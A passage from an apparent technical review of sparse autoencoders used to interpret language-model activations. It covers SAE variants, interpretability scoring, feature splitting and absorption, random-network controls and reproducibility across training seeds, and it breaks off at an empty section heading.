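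The weekdays show how a ReLU latent with a threshold differs from a TopK SAE. Neighbouring days on the circle are about 51 degrees apart, so the inner product of their directions is 0.62. If all seven points are at distance 1 from the centre, a ReLU latent for Monday with a threshold of 0.8 responds only to Monday. But if Tuesday sometimes appears at twice that strength, its inner product with Monday's direction is 1.25, higher than Monday's own value of 1, so no threshold on that direction can include Monday and exclude the stronger Tuesday. A TopK SAE with one atom for each day and K = 1 still selects the correct latent, because Tuesday's latent has a value of 2 and Monday's only 1.25.

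TopK has a different weakness. It allows the same number of active latents for every input, while ReLU and JumpReLU can vary the number. A concept that occupies one dimension might need one latent, and a concept that occupies five might need several. If K suits the larger concept, the smaller one gets latents it doesn't need.

| SAE type | Concepts that no flat boundary separates | Concepts with different numbers of dimensions |
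|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | Yes |
| JumpReLU | No | Yes |
| TopK | Yes, if they differ in angle | No |

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data and on activations from real models. They report that SAEs missed concepts that did not fit the SAEs' assumptions, and they designed a new SAE, SpaDE, to handle both properties. If they are right, two SAEs that reconstruct the same activations equally well may find different concepts, and both may miss some.

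### Hierarchies and matching pursuit

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE for features arranged in trees. They assume that a general concept's direction is at right angles to those of its more specific versions, while concepts on the same level may overlap. Their SAE replaces the usual encoder with matching pursuit, which subtracts each atom it selects before choosing the next. After it removes "animal", for example, it may be easier to tell from the remainder which animal is present.

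They tested it on 20 known concepts. Eleven were parents that never occurred together, and three of these had three children each. Costa and colleagues compared the similarities between the learned atoms with those between the true concepts:

- Standard and BatchTopK SAEs, which share one limit on active latents across a batch of inputs, kept the similarities within a level but mixed children with their parents, a failure known as feature absorption.
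- Matryoshka SAEs separated parents from children but made siblings point away from each other.
- The matching-pursuit SAE preserved both relationships as long as concepts on the same level overlapped only moderately. With greater overlap, it lost accuracy on both.

SynthSAEBench found almost the opposite ranking. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best and matching pursuit did poorly, even though that data also contained trees. Scale may explain much of the disagreement, because 20 concepts give the search few wrong atoms to exploit, while 16,384 features in 768 dimensions give it many. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs also had far fewer latents than the data had features. Costa and colleagues don't present their design as better in general. They warn that its assumption may not suit flat or entangled concepts, and that taking the best atom at each step may miss the best combination.

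### From artificial data to language models

When researchers know the true features, they can distinguish errors that would otherwise look the same, such as an SAE learning the wrong direction and an SAE firing at the wrong time. They can also change one property of the data, such as the overlap between features, while holding the others fixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could link matching pursuit's good reconstruction to this overlap only because they knew the true features and controlled their overlap.

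Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that can't recover features from artificial data, where they are linear by construction, is unlikely to recover them from a real model, where they may not be linear at all. This is reasonable if the artificial data are easier in every important respect, but they may not be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how much they overlap. An SAE that fails because the artificial data contain too many features might do better on a real model.

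They also point out that their test reproduces several results from language models, including that Matryoshka SAEs perform well and that matching pursuit performs poorly on measures other than reconstruction. This suggests that the artificial data share some relevant properties with real activations. However, these results were already known, so reproducing them is weaker evidence than correctly predicting new results would have been.

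Success on synthetic data carries over less well to language models. Group bias adaptation recovered all 128 features in its synthetic test. Chen and colleagues then trained it six times on activations from a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a different random starting point each time. Among the tenth of latents with the highest peak activations, only 3.7 per cent had a close match in another run, compared with 3.2 per cent for TopK. If every run had recovered the same true features, far more of these latents should have matched. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat the synthetic figures as evidence that recovery is sensitive to a method's assumptions, rather than as a ranking of methods for language models.

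## Sparse dictionaries fitted to language-model activations

In word vectors like those that Faruqui and Arora decomposed, a word has the same vector in every sentence. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, computes a new vector for every token (a word or part of a word) at each layer, and that vector depends on the surrounding text. A dictionary fitted to these vectors can therefore include features of a whole passage, such as its language or subject, as well as the senses of single words.

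### Sparse coding in BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied classical sparse coding to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. One of them, Olshausen, had learned edge-like atoms from photographs 25 years earlier. They used the 12-layer version of BERT, which represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so they expected features from early layers to persist in later ones and learned a single overcomplete dictionary for all the layers. An iterative algorithm found the non-negative coefficients that minimised the L1 objective for each vector separately.

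Their most detailed example is an atom for the word "left". Before the first layer, the tokens with the highest coefficients on this atom mix several senses, including left hands, left-wing politics and people who left. By layer 4, the top examples all use "left" as a verb meaning "departed". Yun and colleagues checked this on the Brown corpus, in which annotators marked each word's part of speech. A logistic regression using only this coefficient identified the verbs with an F1 score of 96.5 per cent. A version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3, and a standard tagger scored 94.1.

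The comparison somewhat favours the atom, because the logistic regression only had to sort uses of "left", while the other two systems were general taggers. It also lacks a linear probe on all 768 original numbers, which would show whether the sparse code made the verbs easier to separate. Still, it shows that a single coefficient can encode a distinction that a person would recognise.

Other atoms responded to patterns across several words. For ten of them, Yun and colleagues counted how many of the 200 most strongly activating tokens fitted the label they had given the atom. For an atom labelled as unit conversions, such as "56 inches (140 cm)", none of the tokens fitted at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5 per cent did at layer 8 and 95.5 per cent at layer 10. For an atom labelled as institutions followed by their abbreviations, the share reached only 63 per cent.

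They also tested labels on altered sentences. An atom labelled "consecutive adjectives" had a coefficient of 9.5 on a review that called an album "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun". Replacing those adjectives with other words of praise gave 9.2, and words of criticism gave 8.2, but neutral adjectives such as "natural" and "electronic" gave only 6.2. The atom therefore seems to respond to strong opinions as well as to the grammatical pattern described by its label.

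Yun and colleagues chose which atoms to present and wrote the labels themselves. Their examples show that some atoms are readable, but not how common such atoms are or how they compare with those from other methods.

### How an automated interpretability score works

Answering those questions means judging hundreds of units, which is slow work for people. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI proposed using language models as judges. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a version of their procedure:

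1. Run the model on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and record the unit's activation on every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments that activate the unit most. Show GPT-4 five of them, with the activations, and ask it to describe what the unit responds to.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the description and ten other fragments, five that strongly activate the unit and five chosen at random. Ask it to predict the activation on every token.
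4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the score.

Suppose a unit's activations on the words "She paid five dollars for two apples" are (0, 0, 8, 2, 0, 6, 0). From the description "number words", a judge might predict (0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 10, 0), which has a correlation of 0.96 with the true values. From "amounts of money", it might predict (0, 0, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0), which has a correlation of 0.55. A low correlation can mean that the unit has no clear meaning, that GPT-4 described it wrongly, or that GPT-3.5 predicted badly from a good description.

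Mixing top fragments with random ones can also inflate the score. For example, a unit's activation might vary unpredictably between 6 and 10 throughout passages full of numbers and stay close to zero elsewhere. A judge who predicts the same high value for every token in those passages and zero elsewhere would get a correlation of about 0.94 without explaining any of the variation within a passage. Cunningham and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with random fragments only. Scores fell considerably for all methods, but SAE latents still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers.

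### Small SAEs against other decompositions

Cunningham and colleagues built on toy experiments by Lee Sharkey, a member of the team. They mainly studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their SAEs took activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. This vector has 512 numbers per token in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M. For the main comparison, the SAEs had twice as many latents as input dimensions. The encoder and the atoms shared weights.

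Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 units from each of five sources: the SAE, the original dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, PCA, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data are far from a bell curve. In the early layers, SAE latents scored far higher than units from the other sources, but this advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, ICA was about as good, and in the final layer the SAE offered almost no improvement. They suggest that SAEs may work less well in late layers, or that the scoring is at fault because the best description of a late unit often concerns its effect on the next word, while the judges were given only the text that activated it.

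The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent with the negative score was described as "actions performed by a subject or object", which is vague enough to fit most sentences.

Individual latents were about as interpretable in dictionaries with fewer latents than input dimensions as in overcomplete ones, so width did not explain the gain in interpretability. The wider dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, which means that expansion in this experiment let interpretable latents cover more of what the model represents. Interpretability also improved without extra dimensions for the directions that Klindt and colleagues found in image networks.

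### A one-layer model in detail

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic studied a much simpler model in more depth. They trained a one-layer transformer, then trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on eight billion activation vectors from its 512 neurons. They mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 latents, or eight per neuron.

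Bricken and colleagues had tried more powerful dictionary-learning methods but deliberately chose the weaker SAE, because it scales easily to billions of examples and its encoder resembles the language model's own layers. An iterative method might recover features that the model itself cannot extract from its activations. If so, the amortisation gap that O'Neill and colleagues proved is partly an advantage, although an encoder that matches the model's abilities could still learn the wrong atoms.

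One member of the team rated the interpretability of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Top examples alone can make a polysemantic unit look monosemantic, so he rated examples from 11 activation intervals, from barely active to the maximum. In total, he rated 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The rubric gave credit for a confident explanation that fitted both the activating text and the tokens the unit made more likely. Bricken and colleagues regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis.

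An automated test with Anthropic's model Claude as the judge gave results that agreed with the human ratings. It covered the whole range of activations, with 540 predictions for each unit. A further test measured whether the description of a unit's inputs could predict its effects. Claude was given a description and had to predict whether the unit made particular tokens more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The SAE was trained only on activations, without access to the weights that turn them into predictions, so this agreement between inputs and effects is harder to dismiss as a product of its training.

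The comparison is with single neurons, a weak baseline if the model stores features in superposition. Only one person, a member of the team, rated the units. But the difference is large and does not depend only on top examples.

One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the data and 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the latent. Arabic script accounts for 98 per cent of the tokens that activate it strongly but only 25 per cent of those that barely activate it. The latent also misses some Arabic text, such as the common prefix "al-", which activates another latent instead. *Position* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The Arabic latent meets the first half of that definition well at high activations, but it meets the second half less well because it can be inactive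 on Arabic text.

### From thousands of latents to millions

It was unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They used activations from the residual stream halfway through the network, where they expected to find abstract features. Each SAE had fewer than 300 active latents for an average token and explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations. In the largest SAE, fewer than one latent in 100,000 was active for an average token.

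Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as never active in a sample of ten million tokens:

| Latents | Dead | Remaining latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest but has only about 11 times as many working latents. Some of the "dead" latents may respond to something very rare, since a latent that fires once in a hundred million tokens would probably not fire in the sample.

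Anthropic has not published the model's size, so the expansion ratio is uncertain. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that the largest dictionary has about 2,800 latents per dimension if the model has the same architecture as GPT-3. Most of Cunningham and colleagues' work used two latents per dimension.

Training at this scale takes a lot of computation, and Templeton and colleagues had no direct measure of dictionary quality to guide it. They used the training objective, squared error plus the L1 penalty, as a substitute because dictionaries with a low value tended to have interpretable latents. When computation was split optimally between the number of latents and the number of training steps, the objective fell roughly as a power law as computation increased. The optimal number of latents grew somewhat faster than the optimal number of steps.

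Some of the resulting latents were much more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. It responded more weakly to other bridges and monuments. For this latent and three others, Claude 3 Opus rated how well about a thousand activating examples per latent matched the latent's description, and it judged the most strongly activating ones highly consistent. Templeton and colleagues chose these four because they were easy to interpret, so the ratings are weak evidence about the millions of others.

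In the same year, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Research has since spread beyond the two companies. A 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers 138 studies of SAEs in language processing, many of which used dictionaries that other groups had trained and released.

### Sparsity without shrinkage

The SAEs for Claude and Pythia used an L1 penalty, which shrinks active coefficients. When an atom is active on its own, the penalty reduces its coefficient by the same amount whatever the feature's strength, so weak features lose a larger share and the weakest fall to zero. An SAE could lower the penalty by using longer atoms with smaller coefficients, so Templeton and colleagues multiplied each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom.

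Newer designs separate choosing which latents are active from estimating their values. A gated SAE does this explicitly, with a separate calculation for each step. The sparsity penalty can then limit how many latents are active without shrinking their values.

JumpReLU avoids shrinkage because values above a latent's threshold pass through unchanged. Suppose a latent's weighted sum equals the strength of its feature, but other features sometimes push it up to 0.2 when its own feature is absent. An ordinary ReLU latent can remove this interference by adding a constant of −0.3, but this also turns a strength of 1 into 0.7. Multiplying by 1/0.7 corrects that case, but a strength of 0.5 then comes out as 0.29. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.3 removes the same interference and gives 1 and 0.5 exactly. To keep this benefit, training has to penalise the number of active latents rather than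 the size of their values.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues used, needs no penalty that shrinks the coefficients, but it gives every token the same number of latents. BatchTopK removes that restriction by sharing the budget across a batch. For example, if K = 2 and two tokens have values (5, 4, 3, 0.2) and (2, 0.3, 0.1, 0), TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 0.3 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. A token's code should not depend on the other tokens in its batch, so BatchTopK estimates a fixed threshold during training and applies it afterwards.

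According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK. Results on the language model Gemma 2 2B were mixed as to whether BatchTopK or JumpReLU reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less. All these designs address errors in the size or number of coefficients, but none guarantees that the atoms point in the right directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues attributed most of the difficulty in their synthetic tests to the atoms' directions.

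### Latents that split

A wider dictionary can have several latents for something a narrower one represents with a single latent. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data with letters, digits and two symbols. Their dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

One of the three latents fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. This division helps to predict the next token because the tokenizer puts neighbouring digits in the same token, so after a single digit the next token is unlikely to start with another digit. The third latent puzzled the team until they noticed that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction that researchers would probably not have thought to train a probe for.

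Splitting can also explain latents that seem too simple to be useful. Narrow dictionaries contained latents that fired on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. In wider dictionaries, many latents fired on "P", each in a different context and predicting different continuations. One latent for "the" in mathematical writing predicted words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a more specific one for "the" in machine learning predicted "dataset" and "classifier". One of the wider dictionaries had over a hundred latents that mainly responded to "the".

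Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an ideal set of features exists, and that narrow dictionaries summarise it by merging features with similar directions. On this view, the choice of width is not critical, because a narrow dictionary describes the same features more coarsely. But wider dictionaries did not simply subdivide the latents of narrower ones, since latents sometimes merged as well as split from one dictionary to the next. Cunningham and colleagues also found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no sharp bend in the curve. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition, though they said that confirming it would need many more experiments. If splitting continues at every width, a dictionary's latents depend partly on how many the researcher asked for, and their number does not show how many features the model has.

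### Latents that absorb a general feature

Splitting divides a concept among latents that each remain accurate. Absorption is more misleading, because a latent that appears to be general fails to activate on some examples of its concept. David Chanin and colleagues described absorption using latents for the first letter of a word. A latent that seems to mean "starts with S" may not activate on a word such as "short", because a latent for that word carries the information about its first letter instead.

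The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let f be the direction for "starts with S" and g the direction for the word "short", both of length one and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then f + g, and an SAE can represent it in two ways:

| Code for "short" | Active latents | L1 norm | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for f and one for g | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One latent for f and g combined | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

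Using the combined latent reduces the L1 penalty and, under TopK, frees one of the k places for active latents. The encoder can keep the general latent inactive on "short" by taking the inner product with f − g, which is 1 for other words that start with S and 0 for "short". This resembles the "pink elephant" latent, but here the general latent remains and looks correct. All of its top examples start with S, so reading them would not reveal the exception.

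Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs to address this kind of problem. These SAEs have a series of nested groups of latents, and each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself. Suppose the first group contains the general latent but not the "short" latent. If the general latent doesn't fire on "short", the first group misses both f and g, and its squared error is 2. If it fires, the error is 1. When both groups' errors count equally, absorption therefore adds 1 to the error and reduces the penalty by 0.59λ (ignoring shrinkage), so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7.

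Matryoshka SAEs detected features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic test but reconstructed the data badly. In Costa and colleagues' test, they distorted the similarities between sibling concepts. Nesting thus replaces one assumption about how features are arranged with another.

### What readable latents leave open

These studies show that many latents have strong activations a person can describe, and that this is far more common than for neurons. They provide less evidence about how much of the model these latents cover.

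One way to measure coverage is to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, equivalent to choosing among 40 equally likely next tokens instead of 25. Bricken and colleagues compared the damage with that from setting all the layer's neurons to zero. Their dictionary of 4,096 latents avoided 79 per cent of that damage, and one with 131,072 latents avoided 94.5 per cent. Zeroing every neuron is an extreme baseline, though. They also warn that each further gain may require many more latents, because the remaining features are rare.

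Even perfect reconstruction would not show that the descriptions are complete, because the SAE passes on exact activations, including weak ones that fit no description. A stricter test would replace the activations with ones that a judge predicts from the descriptions alone. Bricken and colleagues estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 latents on a single 4,096-token passage, at 2023 prices.

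Top examples also cannot show whether later layers use a latent. The test in which Claude matched descriptions to the tokens a latent promotes partly addresses this for a one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the output is nearly linear. In a deeper network, later layers can transform or cancel that effect, so researchers have to change the latent and observe what happens.

The distinction matters most for latents with alarming labels. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code, and cautioned against reading too much into their existence. A latent for lying might be active because a character in a story is lying, because the user has asked what a lie is, or because the model is about to generate a false statement. The examples that activate it most strongly could look much the same in each case.

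## Randomised controls and repeated training runs

A latent that responds to one word can have consistent examples and an accurate description even if the language model learned nothing about that word. Randomised controls test for this by scrambling what an interpretability score should depend on and recalculating the score. If a high score is evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found what a model learned, the score should fall when the model has learned nothing. If it doesn't, something else must be producing the score, such as regularities in the text.

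Randomising the language model's weights shows whether a score depends on the model's training, and randomising the SAE's weights shows whether it depends on the SAE's training. Swapping descriptions between latents shows whether a judge uses the descriptions. Retraining an SAE from a different random starting point, or seed, checks the latents themselves, since a latent that appears in only one run depends partly on chance.

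### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions:

- the model as it was before training;
- a model with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
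- a model with the same kind of random weights but the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent tokens at the input.

They also ran a negative control in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token. The same word had a different vector each time it appeared, so no latent could respond to it consistently.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE. In a test called fuzzing, it was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained model, while the negative control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random and trained models about equally well. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding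 that interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Heap and colleagues could still distinguish large trained models from large random ones by the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens. The entropy is zero if the latent responds to only one token, and three bits if it responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract, because the negative control had high entropy too. Only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and a high interpretability score.

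In layer 20 of a random model, one latent responded to "Stark" in the name of the character Tony Stark, the town of Starkville and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. A judge can easily predict when such a latent is active, even though it reflects only a token's spelling.

### Structure that survives a random network

A random network can preserve such latents. If the input is a sparse sum of atoms, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the atoms but not the code z, so an SAE may still find the code. The identity of the current token is already a sparse code, since any particular word is rare in text.

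This argument doesn't cover the non-linear steps that real layers also contain. Heap and colleagues passed three sparse features, compressed into two dimensions, through a small random network with ReLU units, and the output still looked like three overlapping directions. However, random networks may also create sparse structure. When the input was Gaussian noise, SAEs could represent the network's output almost as sparsely as when the input came from sparse features. Heap and colleagues don't determine which effect explains their results on language models.

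Random networks did much worse in Karvonen and colleagues' chess and Othello tests. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because useful concepts in a board game, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse the way rare words are. The random-model control therefore matters most for inputs whose individual tokens already have meaning.

This control shows that a high average interpretability score doesn't prove that an SAE has found learned computation. Some of the latents may still reflect such computation, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

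### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They mainly used Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, and compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen atoms:** the atoms keep their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- **Nearly frozen atoms:** the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
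- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, and only the atoms and the activation thresholds learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents in a middle layer. The probing scores show how accurately a linear probe detects a concept, such as the topic of a news story, using only the one or five latents that best indicate it, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
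|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Nearly frozen atoms | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described each latent and then used the description to predict which passages would activate it. Its predictions were correct 90 per cent of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88 per cent of the time for the SAE with nearly frozen atoms. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

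Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines match trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. In 30 comparisons over three seeds, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30, and did significantly better on one-latent probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Still, on one-latent probing, the trained SAE beat guessing by 0.22 and the one with frozen atoms beat it by 0.19, so most of that gain doesn't require learned atoms. Coates and Ng found much the same for random atoms in image classification.

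When the atoms are frozen, the encoder can still learn, and it alone determines when a latent is active. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on those activations, so freezing the encoder is the more relevant control for them. The frozen-encoder control scored clearly lower on interpretability, which suggests that this score depends on something the encoder learns.

The nearly frozen atoms are less random than they sound. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature is very unlikely to have a similarity of 0.8 or more to any starting direction. The atoms therefore cannot closely match the features, but they can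 still learn a lot about them. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 left less room for learning, but the scores fell only slightly, to 0.64 for one-latent probing and 0.68 for editing.

### A floor under the editing score

The editing test checks whether an edit can change one fact about a subject without changing others. For example, an edit replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others alone. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it leaves every fact alone, including the chosen one.

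In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen SAE for Llama explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485. Similar scores in those layers are therefore weak evidence that random SAEs are as good as trained ones, since neither does much better than no edit. The comparison is more informative in the middle layer of Gemma, where nearly frozen atoms did as well as trained ones, but completely frozen atoms did only slightly better than no edit.

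### Explained variance and missing features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested recovery on synthetic data, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at once. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and average sparsity. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but its atoms matched only three features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The task was possible, since a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.

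In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common. By a rough calculation from the frequencies used, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43 per cent for almost 99 per cent. Because most features are rare, an SAE can miss most of them and still explain most of the variance. This may matter a lot to someone looking for a rare feature, even if it matters little for reconstruction.

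TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models. On Gemma, TopK SAEs with frozen parts were also competitive with fully trained ones.

### Retraining with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Because the order of latents is arbitrary, they matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximise the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoder weights and atoms. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

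By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 latents. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30 per cent. In both cases, more than half of the latents depended on the seed. Chance does not explain the shared latents, because the closest of 32,768 random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15 to a given latent.

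The share of latents with no counterpart in another run fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents were still missing from all eight other SAEs, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many were trained. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorems, because training can stop at different local optima even when a unique best dictionary exists.

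Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but many unshared latents were interpretable too. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its partner in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A researcher who had trained only the other SAE might never have found the citation latent.

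SAEs overlapped less when they had more latents or more active latents, and overlapped more when trained for longer. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. This may explain the higher overlap in earlier results. According to Paulo and Belrose, studies including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had found over 90 per cent of latents shared on GPT-2, using SAEs with smaller dictionaries and ReLU latents.

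Latents with no match in another training run may still represent a real feature. Suppose one SAE represents the circle of weekdays with three atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest atoms have a similarity of 0.5, so none counts as shared, although both SAEs represent the same circle. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of pattern in a synthetic test, where SAEs recovered the space a feature occupied but divided it differently in each run.

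In language models, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. The share of latents that recur therefore understates how similarly two SAEs represent the activations as a whole, but it is still the relevant figure for anyone who treats each latent as a separate discovery.

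Recurrence doesn't show that a latent reflects the model's training, however. An SAE could find the token "Stark" in a random transformer every time.

### Latents that break into others

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs of different sizes find the same units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided further).

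One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to add latents from a larger SAE trained on the same layer. If adding a latent improves reconstruction, that latent contains information the smaller SAE lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already had. Larger SAEs had both kinds of latent, so smaller SAEs miss some information altogether and aren't just coarser versions of larger ones.

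Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues give the example of a small SAE with six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes, and a larger SAE with nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations, as it does with the "pink elephant" latent.

They then trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the atoms of the first. It broke an atom for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This shows that the atom is close to a sum of more general ones, but the language model might still use the combination as a single feature. The parts also depend on the meta-SAE's own seed and width, so they are not necessarily more fundamental. The experiments are better evidence against the idea that a large enough SAE will settle on one list of features than for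 any particular alternative list.

### Labels shared by many latents

A label can describe a latent accurately without distinguishing it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed experts' handwritten labels for 722 latents from two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82 per cent of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared 101 times, but the experts' notes show that the latents it described differed. Some responded mainly in algebra or scientific writing, and others in several languages. On average, knowing a latent's label left as much uncertainty about which latent it was as a choice among about seven equally likely latents.

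These figures probably overstate the problem for a single dictionary. The latents came from many layers, and a feature that persists from one layer to the next should get the same label in each. The collection also isn't a representative sample, since the most common labels concern grammar, especially singular and plural.

The usual scores test whether a description predicts one latent's activity, without comparing that latent with similar ones, so they can't detect when latents share a label. McCann proposes a test in which a judge uses a description to tell passages that activate one latent from passages that activate a close neighbour. If "plural nouns" describes both latents equally well, the judge should do no better than chance. McCann hasn't yet run this test.

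Average scores can also hide problems with the latents that matter most. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured dominance, a latent's share of the total activation on an input. In the SAEs they studied, the ten most frequently active latents typically accounted for 7.8 per cent of the total, and in some SAEs for over 30 per cent. In an unweighted average over 16,000 latents, those ten would count for less than 0.1 per cent. They report that dominant latents were less interpretable than others and more often had near-duplicates. Dominance also tended to be higher in sparser SAEs, so a stronger sparsity constraint may concentrate activity in a few latents instead of dividing it into simpler parts.

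A random sample of test passages can miss everything that a rare latent responds to. If a latent responds only to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, the sample may contain neither, and a judge then cannot notice that a description of the latent covers only one of them.

### Shortcuts in the scoring data

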